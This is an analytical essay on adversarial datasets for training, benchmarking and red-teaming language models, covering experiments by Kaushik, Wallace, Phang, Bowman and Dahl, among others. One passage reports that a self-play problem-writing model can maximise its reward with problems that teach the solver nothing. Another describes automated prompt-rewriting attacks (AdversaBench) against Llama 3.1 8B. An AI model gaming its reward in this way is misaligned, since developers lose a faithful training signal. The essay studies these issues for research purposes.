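Training on adversarial data improved results on adversarial tests but mostly worsened them elsewhere. BERT did significantly better on 9 of 12 outside datasets when trained on ordinary questions rather than adversarial ones, by more than 10 points on six of them. The gap narrowed when the researchers added the new questions to 23,100 existing ones instead of training on them alone.

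Keeping only the successful attacks usually made the training data worse. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions, so bad labels may be part of the reason, as the theory would predict. Kaushik and colleagues don't test this explanation.

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) suspected that one round was too few. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, they ran 20 rounds, about one a day, on just ten passages from old books. Workers wrote sentences that either followed from a passage or did not. One group saw no model, another tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 sentences, of which about 7,000 passed a check by at least three other people. The test set was about 1,000 sentences that experts wrote on the same passages without a model.

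Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds. By round 20, the model trained on sentences from the third group was ahead. It got 84.4% correct and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the latter scored about 79%. Data aimed at the unchanging model gave a result between the two. People scored 93.2%. A newer model, ALBERT, also did better with data from the third group, scoring 85.8% compared with 83.1% with ordinary data. Each adversarial sentence cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but Wallace and colleagues judge the adversarial sentences better value over many rounds.

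The adversarial sentences were longer and more varied than the ordinary ones. A model shown the sentences without their passages scored 69.7% on the adversarial ones, against 75.4% on the ordinary ones, so the adversarial sentences contained fewer of the clues that had undermined SNLI.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The number of rounds explains part of the difference. Kaushik and colleagues stopped after one round, and at that point ordinary data was also ahead in the Wallace experiment. The tests also differed. Wallace's models were trained on about 700 sentences for each passage in the test, whereas Kaushik's models were tested on news articles and biomedical texts. When Wallace and colleagues tested their final models on HANS and MultiNLI, which use other texts, all the training methods did about equally well. Either the twenty rounds or the different task removed the harm that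 Kaushik found after one round, but the twenty rounds did not produce a gain outside the ten passages.

An experiment with many rounds and many kinds of text would settle this, but it would be expensive. The results so far support training on adversarial items when developers can afford many rounds and will use the model on similar material. For a single round meant to improve a model in general, ordinary items are the safer choice.

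The steady gains over 20 rounds are consistent with the theory, under which progress may stall after three rounds but does not have to. Each round in the experiment also added data, while the theory assumes an unlimited supply from the start. Wallace and colleagues stopped at 20 rounds because scores on their validation data were beginning to level off.

No published work appears to repeat either experiment with current language models. The nearest equivalent is self-play, in which one model writes problems and another learns to solve them. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that R-Zero, an earlier self-play method, typically levels off or gets worse after three iterations, while its own method, which aims to keep the problems varied, improves for five. R-Zero's three iterations may match the theory's three rounds only by coincidence, since no human checks the problems and the training works differently.

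Better problem writers may not help either. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) analyses a writer that earns a reward of $s^a(1-s)^b$ when the solver succeeds on a share $s$ of attempts. The writer maximises its reward by keeping the solver's success rate at $s = a/(a+b)$. The paper argues that a sufficiently intelligent writer can do this with problems that teach the solver nothing useful. It suggests tying the problems closely to real material and limiting the amount of self-play.

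### Equal models with unequal scores

Organisers also use adversarial items to rank systems and to find failures before release, but the items' success as training data is little evidence that they work for either purpose. Training data can be unbalanced as long as the model learns from it. Items used for ranking must be fair to every system, which isn't necessary when searching for failures, as long as the failures found are valid.

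Choosing test questions because one model gets them wrong makes the ranking unfair to that model. Suppose models A and B each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. Both fail on 120 questions, A alone fails on another 80, and B alone fails on a different 80. If the organisers keep only the 200 questions that A fails, A scores 0% and B scores 40%. If they instead keep only the questions that B fails, the scores are reversed, even though the two models are equally accurate on the full set.

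The usual solution is to use several targets. If the organisers keep every question that A or B fails, they have 280 questions, and both models score 80/280, or 29%. But a model C that also answers 800 of the original questions correctly, and tends to make different mistakes, might fail only 100 of these 280 and score 64%. Using two targets makes the test fair between A and B, but not between them and other models.

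Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this bias in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used each of 18 language models in turn to filter four existing test sets. For each model, they trained simple classifiers on its internal representations of the items and removed the items that these classifiers usually got right. They then tested all 18 models on the remaining items.

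Filtering with stronger target models produced harder tests. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI test, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest target. The models' ranking also changed from target to target. Some of this was probably chance, because the scores had bunched together between 35% and 45%. But apart from the weakest models, which had no room to fall, nearly every model dropped several places when the researchers filtered the test with the same pretrained model, and none rose. Chance does not explain this pattern. The tested models had been fine-tuned separately from the targets, so the penalty also affects models closely related to a target.

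The evidence is thinner for items written by people. RoBERTa scored well below chance on the two rounds of Adversarial NLI for which it had been the target, while most other models scored near chance. Phang and colleagues draw no strong conclusion from this, since only two of their models had served as targets for human writers. XLNet led RoBERTa only slightly after both had trained on all the rounds, which suggests that the bias against the target can be modest. The researchers advise organisers to test a wide range of models and never to judge a test's difficulty by the target's score.

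They also suggest filtering with a varied group of models, but this would not solve another problem they found. The stronger the target model, the less human annotators had agreed on the labels of the items left after filtering, so a ranking based on those items depends heavily on questions people disagree about.

### What a test of failures leaves out

*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) makes a broader case against ranking models on a test built from a target model's errors. A new model can beat the target by making fewer errors or just by making different ones, which the test does not contain. Researchers therefore have an incentive to build models that are "different without being better". They could, for example, avoid the target's pretraining data so that their model makes different mistakes.

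A short calculation shows how far this can mislead. Let the target get a share $e$ of ordinary cases wrong. Let a new model get a share $r$ of those same cases wrong, and a share $s$ of the cases that the target gets right. Its error rate on ordinary cases is

$$e\,r + (1-e)\,s$$

A test made of the target's errors measures how a new model does on those errors, but not on the cases the target gets right. Suppose the target is right on 90% of ordinary cases, and the new model fixes half of the target's errors but fails on 10% of the cases the target gets right. The new model scores 50% on the adversarial test, where the target scores zero, but it is worse on ordinary cases. Its error rate there is $0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.14$, so it is right 86% of the time, compared with 90% for the target.

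The Kaushik experiment shows how ordinary cases can become rarer in adversarial data. Of 1,130 ordinary questions set aside for development, 148 began with "when", compared with only 50 of the same number of questions that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at dates, so workers asked about them less, and a later model's weakness on dates might have gone unnoticed. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) adds that adversarial items may overemphasise rare events, and that writers may concentrate on a few of the target's weaknesses.

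Kiela and colleagues, who created Dynabench, anticipated some of these objections. They accept that relying only on adversarial items increases the risk of unnatural data, but reply that organisers can keep the earlier rounds so that models don't forget old skills, and that annotators will fix any model's biases "in the limit" by exploiting its weaknesses. Keeping the earlier rounds is sensible, but the claim about the limit is too strong. Using a mathematical model of the process, Shirali and colleagues proved that some errors can survive indefinitely even with perfect annotators and every earlier round kept.

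A better repair is to measure $s$ directly, with a random sample of ordinary items. Organisers who filter an existing pool can do this with little extra work by keeping some of the items they would have thrown away. They know what share of the pool was selected and what share was rejected, so they can weight the scores on the two parts to recover the population score. This does not work for items that people invent to fool a model, because nobody knows how often such items would occur in ordinary use, so scores on them do not estimate performance on any natural population.

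Bowman and Dahl see a place for adversarial competitions alongside conventional benchmarks. Organisers would let people attack each of several systems and compare how hard it is to find valid failures. This is fairer than testing every system on one shared set of failures, because each system faces its own attackers. If the organisers assign attackers to systems at random, the verified error rates are comparable too. However, they would need about 3,200 items per system to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an 8% error rate from a 10% one at the usual 5% significance level, and more if attackers repeat successful tricks.

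### Running out of failures

Failures become harder to find as models improve. In the Wallace experiment, workers fooled the retrained model less and less often, while their success rate against the unchanging model stayed roughly constant. At Dynabench's estimate of $1 for each Adversarial NLI item, a verified failure costs about $12 if one item in 12 fools the model, and $100 if one in 100 does.

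Writers under this pressure may also produce worse questions. In *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge*, Sung, Mondal and Boyd-Graber (2024) gave question writers language models and search tools to help them see why a question had failed to fool a model. The paper reports that the writers produced some interesting, difficult questions but sometimes resorted to ambiguous, subjective or confusing ones. It proposes measures of question quality and rewards for good questions, which would discourage tricks but make each model failure even more expensive to find.

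As real failures become rarer, label errors also make up a larger share of apparent failures. This already affects Humanity's Last Exam. *HLE-Verified* (2026) examined the exam questions that did not pass its first round of checks and found many more invalid or doubtful answers and explanations than invalid or doubtful problem statements. It does not establish how many of these faults got through because the organisers kept questions that models failed.

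Models can write attacks much more cheaply than people can, but so far these attacks have been better for finding failures than for ranking models. *Evaluating from Benign to Dynamic Adversarial* (2025) describes a game in which language models wrote questions to stump one another. Most of the questions tested factual knowledge, and they did not separate the best models well.

### Finding failures before release

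Most objections to adversarial rankings matter much less when the goal is to repair a system. The test items can target one model, since that is the model about to be released. They don't need to represent ordinary use, provided the failures they expose are real and serious enough to fix. The successful attacks on published image-classifier defences are good evidence for this use, because they found weaknesses that the designers' own tests had missed.

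The direct evidence for language models is thinner. Khandelwal (2026) built *AdversaBench*, a program that rewrites prompts in five ways, tries them on a model, and uses three automatic judges to decide whether the answer is a failure, with another to settle disagreements. All 45 starting prompts led to a confirmed failure in the small model Llama 3.1 8B. In a test of 15 of the resulting prompts, the attacks carried over to a model with about nine times as many parameters, which suggests that they did not depend only on the small model's quirks. But the target was deliberately weak, the study was small, and automatic judges can be wrong.

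A round that finds no failures is much harder to interpret than one that finds some. If attackers make 300 independent attempts and all of them fail, the developer can be 95% confident that such attempts succeed less than 1% of the time. That figure applies only to attackers with the same skill, tools and patience, and it is not an estimate of how often ordinary users will encounter a failure.

After each repair, developers also have to pay people to look for new failures. A model trained on the failures that attackers found may have learned only those cases, or may have replaced one shortcut with another, as BERT probably did with passive sentences after its extra training. Rerunning the old attacks would detect neither problem.
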